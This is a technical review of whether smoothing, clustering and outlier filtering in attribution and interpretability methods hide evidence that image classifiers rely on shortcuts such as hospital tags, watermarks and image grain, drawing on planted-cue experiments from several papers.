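A fine-grained cue in an image can produce a coarse map. Stripes cover the whole zebra, so a smoothed map may show a bright zebra, and the engineer would approve it. The network in the experiment also classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence, and nothing in the zebra's map would have led her to expect this. The raw map might not have helped her either, since it would also be bright on the animal. This is largely a limitation of attribution maps in general, which show where a cue is but not what it is.

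Nobody seems to have tested this directly by planting a fine-grained shortcut in a model and comparing its attribution maps with and without a low-pass filter. Wang and colleagues did not examine attribution maps, and Muzellec and colleagues planted no shortcuts in their main experiments. The case against low-pass filtering therefore rests on how the filter works, with no estimate of how often it removes evidence of a shortcut.

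### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues directly tested SmoothGrad by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background as cues. Besides knee radiographs and dog photographs, they used hand radiographs, which the model had to sort into five bone-age categories. They used the 85% and 10% cut-offs described earlier to tell defective models from normal ones, and trained five models of each type. They then compared four attribution methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 15% noise.

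Three measures summarise the results, all on the similarity scale described earlier, where identical images score 1:

- **Known-cue detection** compares the defective model's map, on an image that contains the cue, with an ideal map that highlights only the cue.
- **Cause for concern** compares the defective model's map with a normal model's map on an image without the cue. If the two look alike, someone who doesn't know about the cue has nothing to go on.
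- **False alarm** compares the same two models on an image with the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

The table adds SmoothGrad and the bone-age task to the earlier comparison of plain gradient maps from defective and normal models:

| Similarity to a map that highlights only the tag | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, model that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
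| Plain gradient, normal model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad, model that relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, normal model | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Difference | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Smoothing hardly changed how well the defective model's map matched the ideal, as one would expect from a method that averages over similar images rather than neighbouring pixels. It did affect false alarms, but inconsistently. On dogs and bone age, SmoothGrad separated the two models slightly better than plain gradients did. On knees, it removed nearly all of the already small difference between them, because the normal model's map now highlighted the tag almost as much as the defective model's did. The individual scores have standard errors of up to 0.035, so I would not rely much on any one of these changes.

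The other cues are harder to assess. For the blurred background, known-cue detection on bone age was poor with both methods, at 0.21 for plain gradients and 0.20 for SmoothGrad. But another table in the appendix gives 0.70 and 0.84 for what looks like the same quantity, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The only sign that smoothing does meaningful harm is in the same set of appendix tables, where the figure for the stripes drops from 0.78 to 0.68. Stripes are the finest-grained of the three cues, so the drop should be checked, but it is weak evidence because these tables conflict with the main results.

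The cause-for-concern measure also has a problem. On images without the tag, maps from the defective and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Adebayo and colleagues' scale classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' maps looked rather different, yet they conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown cue. That conclusion fits Guided Backprop much better. This method discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75.

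The engineer still needs to know the similarity between two normal models trained from different starting points. If it is also about 0.35, the difference is ordinary variation and the engineer learns nothing from it, but if it is 0.8, the maps did contain a warning.

The user study doesn't depend on this measure, and it supports the paper's pessimistic conclusion. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the defective models was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they knew about the possible cues, and 4 among people who saw only the model's predictions. The maps made people more hesitant, but no group saw plain gradient maps, so the study can't show whether smoothing helped or hurt.

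### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to predict from a single explanation which group the model came from, and tested it on 60 held-out models. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the test covers many models with different starting points, ordinary variation between models can't explain a high score.

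The maps came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On pictures of simple two-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was random noise over the whole image. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98.7% of the time for all three cues. It did almost as well on three-dimensional images without the cue, from a class not linked to it, where a person looking at the map would notice nothing unusual.

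The noise result is the most relevant to filtering because noise over the whole image is about as fine-grained as a cue can be, and the maps still showed that a model relied on it. Repeating the experiment after applying a low-pass filter to the maps would show how much of that evidence the filter destroys. A filter that works only on a finished map can make it easier to read but cannot add information about the model. SmoothGrad can add information because it takes a new measurement of the model for each noisy copy of the image.

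The engineer could not use this classifier. It learned from 140 models whose status Cardozo and colleagues already knew, all trained on the same task with the same cue, but she has only one model and doesn't know what to look for. The result shows that the maps contain the evidence, but not how anyone would find it.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the similarity scores on artificial heatmaps. For known-cue detection, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and one made of random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between random images, so the score evidently depends heavily on how the maps are prepared, and values from the two papers are not comparable. In the same test, adding noise to the perfect heatmaps cut the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 70%. This is a fair argument for removing noise, since it can hide a shortcut even from a machine.

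### Pruning that makes the cue clearer

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, provide the best case for filtering. Their filter works on the network, before any method computes a map, and it removes connections that contribute little to the particular image under study. It first makes altered copies of that image by cropping, masking and recolouring it. For each layer $i$, with inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ on those copies, it then looks for weights that reproduce the outputs with only $k_i$ connections left:

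$$\tilde{W}_i = \underset{\|W\|_0 \le k_i}{\arg\min}\ \|W X_i - Y_i\|_2^2$$

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so pruning is meant to keep only the connections that matter for the image being explained. Any attribution method can then run on the pruned network, and the original network stays unchanged.

To test this, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain emoji. They scored each map by the chance that a random pixel inside the emoji ranked above a random pixel outside it. Pruning raised that score from 87.9% to 96.2% for plain gradients, and from 91.0% to 96.6% on average over ten methods. An older approach, which thins out the final layer once for all images, reached 91.5%. In one example, a heart emoji made the network label a fox "goose". The raw map's highlights were spread across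 the fox, and pruning removed those misleading highlights while keeping the ones on the emoji.

The amount of pruning in each layer came from a search for the settings that made planted emojis most visible, which favours the pruning method. The settings also worked for other emojis, and on clean images a faster version improved pixel-insertion scores for eight of the ten attribution methods, which did not include SmoothGrad. It made LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered images, clearly worse, lowering its score from 73.2 to 65.4.

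A bigger reservation is that the emoji determined almost the whole answer. Pruning keeps whatever is needed to reproduce each layer's output, so a dominant cue should survive it. A hospital tag that only moves borderline knees into Grade 2 contributes less to those outputs, so pruning might remove it.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also showed 24 volunteers pictures generated to show what a unit responds to, and asked which of two image regions had activated the unit. Volunteers chose the expected region 69.8% of the time with pruning and 56.7% without. The study involved no planted shortcut. The expected region came from another attribution method applied to the original network, so the study measures agreement between tools.

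### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with planted cues give some indirect evidence about smoothing because they compare methods of different coarseness. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained with a 5-by-5 marker in the top left corner. It compares plain gradients with Grad-CAM, which computes a small, coarse map from the network's last layers and enlarges it to fit the image. On marked images, the map's brightest point fell on the marker 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. On images without the marker, it still fell on that corner 56% of the time with plain gradients and 92% with Grad-CAM.

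The coarser map highlighted the shortcut's location more consistently, even in images without the marker. This would be very useful to the engineer, since most of her films may not carry the tag. A peak in that corner is evidence of the shortcut only if Grad-CAM seldom peaks there for a model without it. The result may also depend on the marker always being in the same place, which gives the network a fixed location to respond to. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), Grad-CAM missed the cause of an error when the planted patch was absent from the test image. Tracing the error to the training images that had influenced it, and to the pixels within them, revealed the patch.

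False alarms also remain a problem. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness in which attributions highlighted visually prominent features, whether or not they helped with the task. A hospital tag stands out on a dark film, so a map may highlight it for that reason alone. This fits the high scores that normal models got in the tag experiment, and averaging or blurring the map probably would not fix it.

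*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants shortcuts in training images at four rates and measures how much influence each attribution method assigns to a fixed list of real concepts in the image. As a model comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the influence assigned to real concepts should fall too. For one method, which explains the model through a simpler model built on concepts, the correlation between this accuracy and the assigned influence was −0.84 on photographs of faces. The method assigned real concepts the most influence when every training image had the shortcut and the model had largely stopped using those concepts. An engineer who treated strong, sensible-looking attributions as evidence that a model was sound would therefore have had the most confidence in the worst model.

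Some recent papers still judge maps partly by whether they look sensible. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) attributes grainy maps to features that duplicate one another, and trains networks to keep their features uncorrelated. It includes a test that doesn't depend on appearance, in which accuracy on handwritten digits falls faster when the pixels its maps rank highest are deleted. But it also counts "object-focused" maps and less background as successes, much as *SmoothGrad* did nine years earlier. The method also changes the network, so a cleaner map may mean that the new network relies less on the background, or only that its reliance has become harder to see. Testing with a planted background cue would distinguish the two.

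Other tools average attributions over regions or whole datasets, and this smoothing can hide a small or rare cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments and records the mean attribution of each. Suppose a tag of 100 pixels, with ten times the attribution of its surroundings, falls inside a segment of 2,500 pixels. The tag raises the segment's mean by only 36%, and if one image in fifty has the tag, the average over all images rises by less than 1%. A segment that fitted the tag exactly would prevent the dilution within each image, but when Adebayo and colleagues ran segmentation software on tagged images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them.

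*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead ranks fixed blocks of the image by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models across a dataset. This can reveal a cue too weak to notice in any single map, as long as it stays in roughly the same place. Hospital tags often vary in position, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that audits can miss shortcuts that move around or appear in only some of the images.

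## Shortcuts found among unusual explanations

Averaging attribution maps over a dataset can hide a cue that appears in only a few images. Comparing the individual maps can reveal it, because the maps for those images may look unlike the rest. Some researchers have found shortcuts by looking for such unusual explanations. Other shortcuts were noticed because the cue was in so many images that anyone who read a few maps would see it. A filter that drops rare or odd explanations would have removed evidence of the first kind of shortcut but kept evidence of the second.

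### The source tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

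Lapuschkin and colleagues made attribution maps for both classifiers using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag from a website of horse pictures. About one in five horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years that researchers had been using the benchmark.

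To check that the classifier used the tag, the researchers edited the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

People first found this shortcut by reading maps one at a time, which was easier because the tag was common. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen horse maps has an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once. If only one photograph in fifty had it, the chance would be 18%.

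### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues then automated part of the search with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image in a class, shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid, and links each one to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. If $w_{ij}$ is 1 for linked maps and 0 otherwise, the links define a matrix

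$$L = D - W, \qquad d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

where $D$ has the values $d_i$ on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of $L$ show how many groups the maps form. There is one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the rest, and a group with only a few outside links adds an eigenvalue close to zero. A sudden jump after the first few eigenvalues therefore suggests how many groups are worth looking at, and a person then inspects some maps from each.

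For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. The odd groups appeared only in the maps of the model that had learned the shortcut.

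Shrinking the maps is a coarse filter, but here it preserved the evidence of the shortcut. The paper reports similar results even with a 5-by-5 grid, and the average of all the classifier's horse maps was also bright at the bottom left. Shrinking and averaging kept the evidence intact because the tag received much of the relevance and stayed in roughly the same place. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes another filter, which separates random artifacts in an explanation from the model's systematic behaviour. It still marked the horse watermark with high certainty.

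Since people already knew about the tag, the horse result only shows that clustering can recover a known shortcut. The method found a new shortcut in the neural network's aeroplane maps, a small group of which highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the gaps at these edges by copying pixels from the photograph's border, which for aeroplanes usually produced a plain strip of sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had read maps from all 20 classes without noticing this. They confirmed that the network was using these strips by filling the gaps in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain colours lowered it less. Adding strips of a suitable plain colour to photographs without aeroplanes raised the score.

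A filter that discarded small groups of maps as anomalies would have removed the evidence for this shortcut. SpRAy also has a minimum group size. A group can be completely separate only if it has at least $k+1$ members, because each map links to $k$ others and a smaller group would have links leading outside it. With 1,000 maps, $k$ is about 7, so a cue must appear in at least eight images to form a separate group. A tag on one film in fifty would appear in about 20, which is more than enough, but only if its maps resembled one another. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out that SpRAy may miss cues whose shape and position vary, and that it needs a lot of human supervision.

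### Water under the boats

In almost every boat photograph, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised the boat by the water in the lower part of the picture. The boat itself often counted as evidence against the label because it covered the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

An outlier filter would not remove this evidence, because maps that highlight water are normal for the class. A search for outliers might also miss it. SpRAy did rank boats as the second most suspicious class for this classifier, because some of the maps formed loosely separate groups, but a shortcut that worked identically in every image would produce one large, compact group.

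Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on rarity. For each image, they divided the average positive relevance outside the box that people had drawn around the object by the average inside it. Boats stood out clearly on this measure, but it gave little sign of the network's reliance on padding, which was a minor influence on most aeroplane photographs. The engineer with the knee radiographs would need both kinds of search, and someone to outline the joint on each film.

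### Outliers among a network's units

Bykov and colleagues looked for odd units inside a network. They reasoned that a unit that detects watermarks should behave differently from units that detect parts of animals or vehicles.

To compare two units, their method first generates images that excite each of them as strongly as possible. For unit $i$, it then records the average response of every unit in the layer to those images, which gives a list $r_i$. The distance between units $i$ and $j$ depends on the angle between their lists:

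$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}{2}}$$

Units that respond to similar things are a small distance apart. A standard outlier detector then picks the units that are unusually far from their neighbours.

Generating the images has an advantage over choosing them from a dataset, because the dataset may lack the cue. One unit in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate the unit are misleading about what it detects. Someone who relied on them might dismiss the unit as incoherent.

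In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether outlier detectors could pick out the ten digit outputs. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranked a digit output as more unusual than a photograph output, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five detectors, two versions of their distance scored about 0.9, and ordinary correlation scored 0.8. Another version, which they went on to use, averaged 0.76 but scored 0.87 with the detector they chose.

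They then searched three widely used ImageNet networks, with the detector set to flag about 1% of the units in one layer:

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Flagged units that seem to detect Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |

ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so these units are suspicious. If a tool had deleted all 29 flagged units as noise, six of them, or 21%, would have been potential evidence of a shortcut. That is about ten times the rate in the invented example with 40% erasure, and a reviewer who read all 29 would very likely have noticed the evidence. The 21% may be too high for networks in general, because the paper concentrates on layers where the search found something. In CLIP, the strongest of six outliers detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to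 detect rare but natural things.

Even with a high hit rate, deleting the outliers in ResNet18 would have removed only the clearest evidence of the watermark and left weaker evidence in other units. The flagged unit scored 0.94, on the same kind of scale, at telling images with Chinese characters from the same images without them. Several neighbouring units that the detector had not flagged did nearly as well. What the filter removes also depends on its threshold. In DenseNet121, the detector flagged a unit for Latin text only when Bykov and colleagues raised the limit from 1% to 3.5%.

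These results show that the units detect characters, but not that the network's predictions depend on them. There is some evidence of this dependence for ResNet18. When Bykov and colleagues fed it the images generated for the suspicious units, it mostly predicted a few classes such as "carton", which earlier research had linked to Chinese watermarks. They did not ablate the units. They also found that the DenseNet121 units still detected characters after further training on chest radiographs, with the Latin-text unit's score falling only from 0.84 to 0.81. A hospital's model could therefore inherit a tag detector from a network that was never trained on radiographs.

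The method relies on undesirable units being a minority. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that if most units in a layer had learned the same undesirable behavior, those units would no longer look unusual.

### Faint relevance in the background

Models that learn without labels also pick up shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest radiographs and is based on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on images from one of its two sources, but it gave false positives for 10 of the 25 healthy patients (40%) from the other.

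To find out why, they used an attribution method that breaks down the similarity a model finds between two images into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each image. For pairs of COVID-positive radiographs, the similarity came largely from written annotations. The display does some filtering by merging pixels into patches and omitting pairs whose contribution is close to zero, but the annotations contributed enough to remain visible.

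A second case is more worrying for anyone who filters noise from relevance maps. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a product photograph by its distance from the most similar photographs of defect-free products. The maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, but they also assigned some relevance to background pixels unrelated to the defect. This looks like ordinary speckle, and an engineer might well welcome a tool that removed it.

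Kauffmann and colleagues instead broke the explanation down by spatial frequency. They inserted a step that converts the image into frequencies and back, which leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets the attribution method assign relevance to each frequency as well as each pixel. The background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, which suggested that the detector depended on fine grain in the images.

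To test this, they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a version that smooths away fine grain. The images were arguably better, but the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the images before they reached the detector largely solved the problem, with an F1 score of 0.94 for the old software and 0.93 for the new version.

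Blurring the input removed the detector's reliance on grain. If the map had been blurred instead, the detector would still have relied on grain, but the evidence would have disappeared, and the remaining highlights on the defects would have looked like proof that the detector was sound. This is the clearest case here of apparent noise pointing to a real weakness, although Kauffmann and colleagues did not test a map filter. A filter for rare explanations would not have hidden the problem, because the grain contributed a little to many images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests that such problems are common in this field. Every detector in that study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, each in a different way.

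### Discarding segments before scoring them

Some tools routinely remove outliers. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which tries to find the visual concepts that a classifier uses for a class without anyone naming them first. In the paper's main experiments, ACE took 50 images of a class and cut each one at three levels of detail, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gave 7,250 segments in all. ACE resizes each segment, runs it through a network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then removes segments far from the centre of their group before scoring each group's importance. The score is the share of the class's images for which moving the activations towards the concept raises the class score.

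Ghorbani and colleagues explain the removal with photographs of police vans. Asphalt appears in nearly all of them, so its segments form a group. If grass appears in only one, its segments are too few to form a group, and ACE should remove them as unrelated to the class. The grass probably is unrelated, but segments can be too few to form a group and still be related to the class. ACE never measures whether the classifier responds to the segments it removes.

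ACE would probably miss a hospital tag that appears on one film in fifty. A sample of 50 films would contain one tagged film on average, and there is a 36% chance that it would contain none. One tagged film yields about three segments that include the tag, one for each level of detail, and some of these may show mostly other things. The segments would almost certainly end up as outliers in a group of something else. If the hospital tag were as common as the horse tag, the sample would contain about ten tagged films. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the importance score works well with 10 to 20 examples, so ACE would then have a reasonable chance of finding the tag.

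The filter makes the output easier to understand. Keeping every stray segment would have made the groups less coherent and the importance scores harder to trust. When people had to spot the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for human-labelled ones. But such tests cover only what the filter kept.

ACE readily finds shortcuts that appear in most images, but its outlier removal may discard rare ones. For basketball, ACE rated players' jerseys as the most important concept, above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images and found jerseys in 48. The outlier removal had kept the jerseys, as expected for such a large group.

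*Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) later applied ACE and removed dissimilar segments in the same way, and *FastCAV* (2025) used this approach to test a faster way of computing concept directions.

The table shows how a filter for rare or odd results would probably have affected each of these cues. The last column is an inference except for the jerseys, which ACE reported after removing outliers.

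| Cue | How common it was | How people found it | Likely effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse photographs | About 20% of the class | Reading individual maps | Survives, unless the tool shows only the main group |
| Padding around aeroplanes | A small group of maps | Clustering maps | Could disappear |
| Water under boats | Almost all of the class | Reading individual maps | Survives |
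| Basketball jerseys | 48 of 50 images | Grouping segments | Survives |
| Chinese characters in ImageNet networks | A few units per layer | Searching for outlier units | Loses its clearest evidence |
| Grain in product photographs | Faint but widespread | Splitting maps by frequency | Survives, though smoothing could hide it |

Most of these shortcuts would have remained visible after filtering, but a list of known cases can't show that filtering rarely erases shortcuts. People often found these cases by reading a modest number of maps, which is more likely to reveal common cues than rare ones.

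### Concepts the model never learned

Searching for oddities also produces false findings. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one when they compared how often the neural network recognised horses in photographs with and without hurdles. It did better with hurdles, which looks like a shortcut, but the maps showed that it was using the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Photographs with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, a view that was easy for the network to recognise.

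Linear probes are especially prone to this error, because a probe can predict a concept from activations whenever the concept correlates with something the model does represent. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this on skin-cancer classifiers. They trained one on images without any microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then audited it on images in which they had added the outline of a microscope lens, mostly to melanomas, and varied how strongly this artifact correlated with the diagnosis. As the correlation rose, so did the probe's score for the artifact, reaching as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes. An even split would give each 5.6%, so an auditor could easily have taken the artifact for an important shortcut. With their own method, ICON, the artifact's score stayed below 1% in the last two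 layers in all nine audits.

ICON asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others have had their share. It starts with a table of activations $H$, with one row per image, and a table $C$ that lists the concepts present in each image along with the correct answer. It looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

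$$\max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ Cv), \qquad \|u\| = \|v\| = 1$$

It subtracts what this pair accounts for, looks for the next pair, and stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and concepts. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their weights and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain. The results for a layer add up to one:

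$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Here $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share of concept $k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of the supplied concepts explains.

Suppose that the knee grade and the hospital tag would each explain 50% of the variance alone, and 60% together. ICON credits whichever has the larger weight with 50% and the other with 10%. No calculation can determine which of them the shared 40% belongs to, so ICON uses a convention that gives it all to the one with the larger weight. This filter removes many false alarms, but it could also shrink the score of a real shortcut that closely follows the correct answer.

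It did not do so in the tests with planted shortcuts. Across ten skin-cancer models trained with the microscope artifact in 0% to 90% of melanomas, the artifact's share of the total for all supplied concepts rose from about zero to 43% at the output. In simulated images, where Rane and colleagues knew the true importance of every concept, ICON's scores still had sizable errors of 0.34 and 0.22 in two internal layers, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). The best alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

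ICON also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A model trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed the model's output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The probe had also ranked sex highly, but alongside several health-related concepts, so it pointed less clearly to sex as the shortcut.

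### What a small score can hide

A low ICON score is weaker evidence against a rare shortcut than against a common one. If a tag appears on a fraction $p$ of films and shifts the model's score by $d$ standard deviations, it accounts for about $p(1-p)d^2$ of the score's variance. A tag that appears on one film in fifty and shifts the score by half a standard deviation accounts for about 0.5%. An auditor who ignored everything below 1% would miss this shortcut, even though it could change the grades of many of the patients whose films have the tag.

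One of the brain-scan results shows that scores this small, which most people would skip, can reflect a real dependence. ICON gave the date of the scan a share of only 0.4% for a model that estimates a person's age. A separate statistical test found that the model's estimates did depend on the date, even after accounting for age and seven other concepts. The test confirmed the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, all with shares of 0.4% or less. It did not confirm employment status, which the probe had ranked highest after age.

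In the same model, age explained about 77% of the variance in the estimates, and about 22% remained unexplained by age or any of the 30 concepts supplied. Some unexplained variance is expected because the estimates were wrong by 2.9 years on average, and such errors do not follow age. But researchers hope to use the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of disease, so the unexplained part contains much of what they care about. Rane and colleagues say that a large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way that weighted sums cannot capture. ICON can't distinguish between these two cases or identify the missing concept.

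A shortcut the engineer hasn't listed may not show up in the unexplained share. Rane and colleagues include the correct answer among the concepts, partly to stand in for genuine signs of disease that nobody has labelled, but it would also stand in for an unlabelled hospital tag. If the tag correlates with Grade 2 and isn't listed, ICON will attribute some of its influence to the grade, which makes the model look better than it is. The engineer would have to suspect the tag before she could use ICON to confirm or dismiss it.

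### Cues that people cannot see

People cannot recognise some shortcuts by eye. Networks can identify a person's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot say which features indicate it. If one sex is overrepresented among the patients in the training data, a model may use those features to diagnose disease. Its attribution maps would then highlight ordinary-looking brain tissue, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

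*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using the block-ranking method described earlier to compare three models. One is the model under audit, another was trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and the third predicts sex. If the audited model ranks image regions more like the sex predictor and less like the balanced model, it is probably using features related to sex. Auditors don't have to recognise those features, but they must suspect that sex matters and have a record of each patient's sex.

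Achara and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, chest radiographs and brain scans. They report that its results tracked the strength of the association in the training data, distinguished shortcuts confined to one region from more diffuse ones, and remained stable when they retrained the models. The evidence is still correlational, since two models may use the same region for different reasons.

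The method suits cues that affect most images. It can combine the rankings by taking each region's median rank over the test set, which keeps a few unusual maps from distorting the result. But if the tag appeared in the corner of only one knee film in fifty, the corner's median rank would hardly change, even if the model ranked the corner first every time the tag was there.

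## Unusually large activations

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models, contain a few activations that are far larger than the rest and appear on nearly every input. Researchers often remove these activations to see everything else more clearly. Studies have found that many models stop working without them, so they are not noise, but an activation can be essential to a model without revealing anything about shortcuts.

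### Where the large values appear

A transformer uses attention to update each token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Vision transformers do the same with images, treating each small square patch as a token.

In language models, an outlier dimension is a position in the vector where values are unusually large or variable across most tokens. A massive activation is a single number that is larger still but occurs at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, use the term for activations whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 numbers that one layer computed for a short text. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

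An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. In vision transformers, a few patches have vectors with a much larger norm, or length, than the rest. These high-norm patches often receive a lot of attention too, so they appear as bright specks on attention maps.

Large values can make comparisons between vectors meaningless. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated sentences both have the value 100 in one dimension and random values of about 1 or −1 in the other 767. Their cosine similarity is about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measures how much such comparisons depend on a few dimensions by deleting the one, three or five that contribute most. A gentler option is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the constant 100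 but keeps any variation around it, which is where a trace of a shortcut would be.

Researchers usually handle attention sinks by leaving the first token out of the analysis, which can preserve evidence. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has the value 2,500 in some dimension and the others differ by about 1. The standard deviation is then about 249, so standardising with the first token included would shrink the ordinary differences to about 0.004, and a real signal in that dimension would look negligible.

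For images, researchers can denoise the finished feature map, adjust the attention in the last layer, or add register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and absorb the large values.

### Essential but nearly constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them at the layer where they first appear and then running the rest of the model. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts also did no harm, leaving accuracy at 68.94%.

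Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. The table shows some of their results as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
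| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Some models collapse without their massive activations, while others hardly change. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse.

For shortcuts, the last column matters more than the one before it. Setting a value to zero tests whether the model depends on it, while setting it to its mean tests whether the model depends on its variation. A shortcut makes a model respond differently when a cue is present, so a value that is the same with and without the cue can't signal the cue's presence, even if the model would fail without that value.

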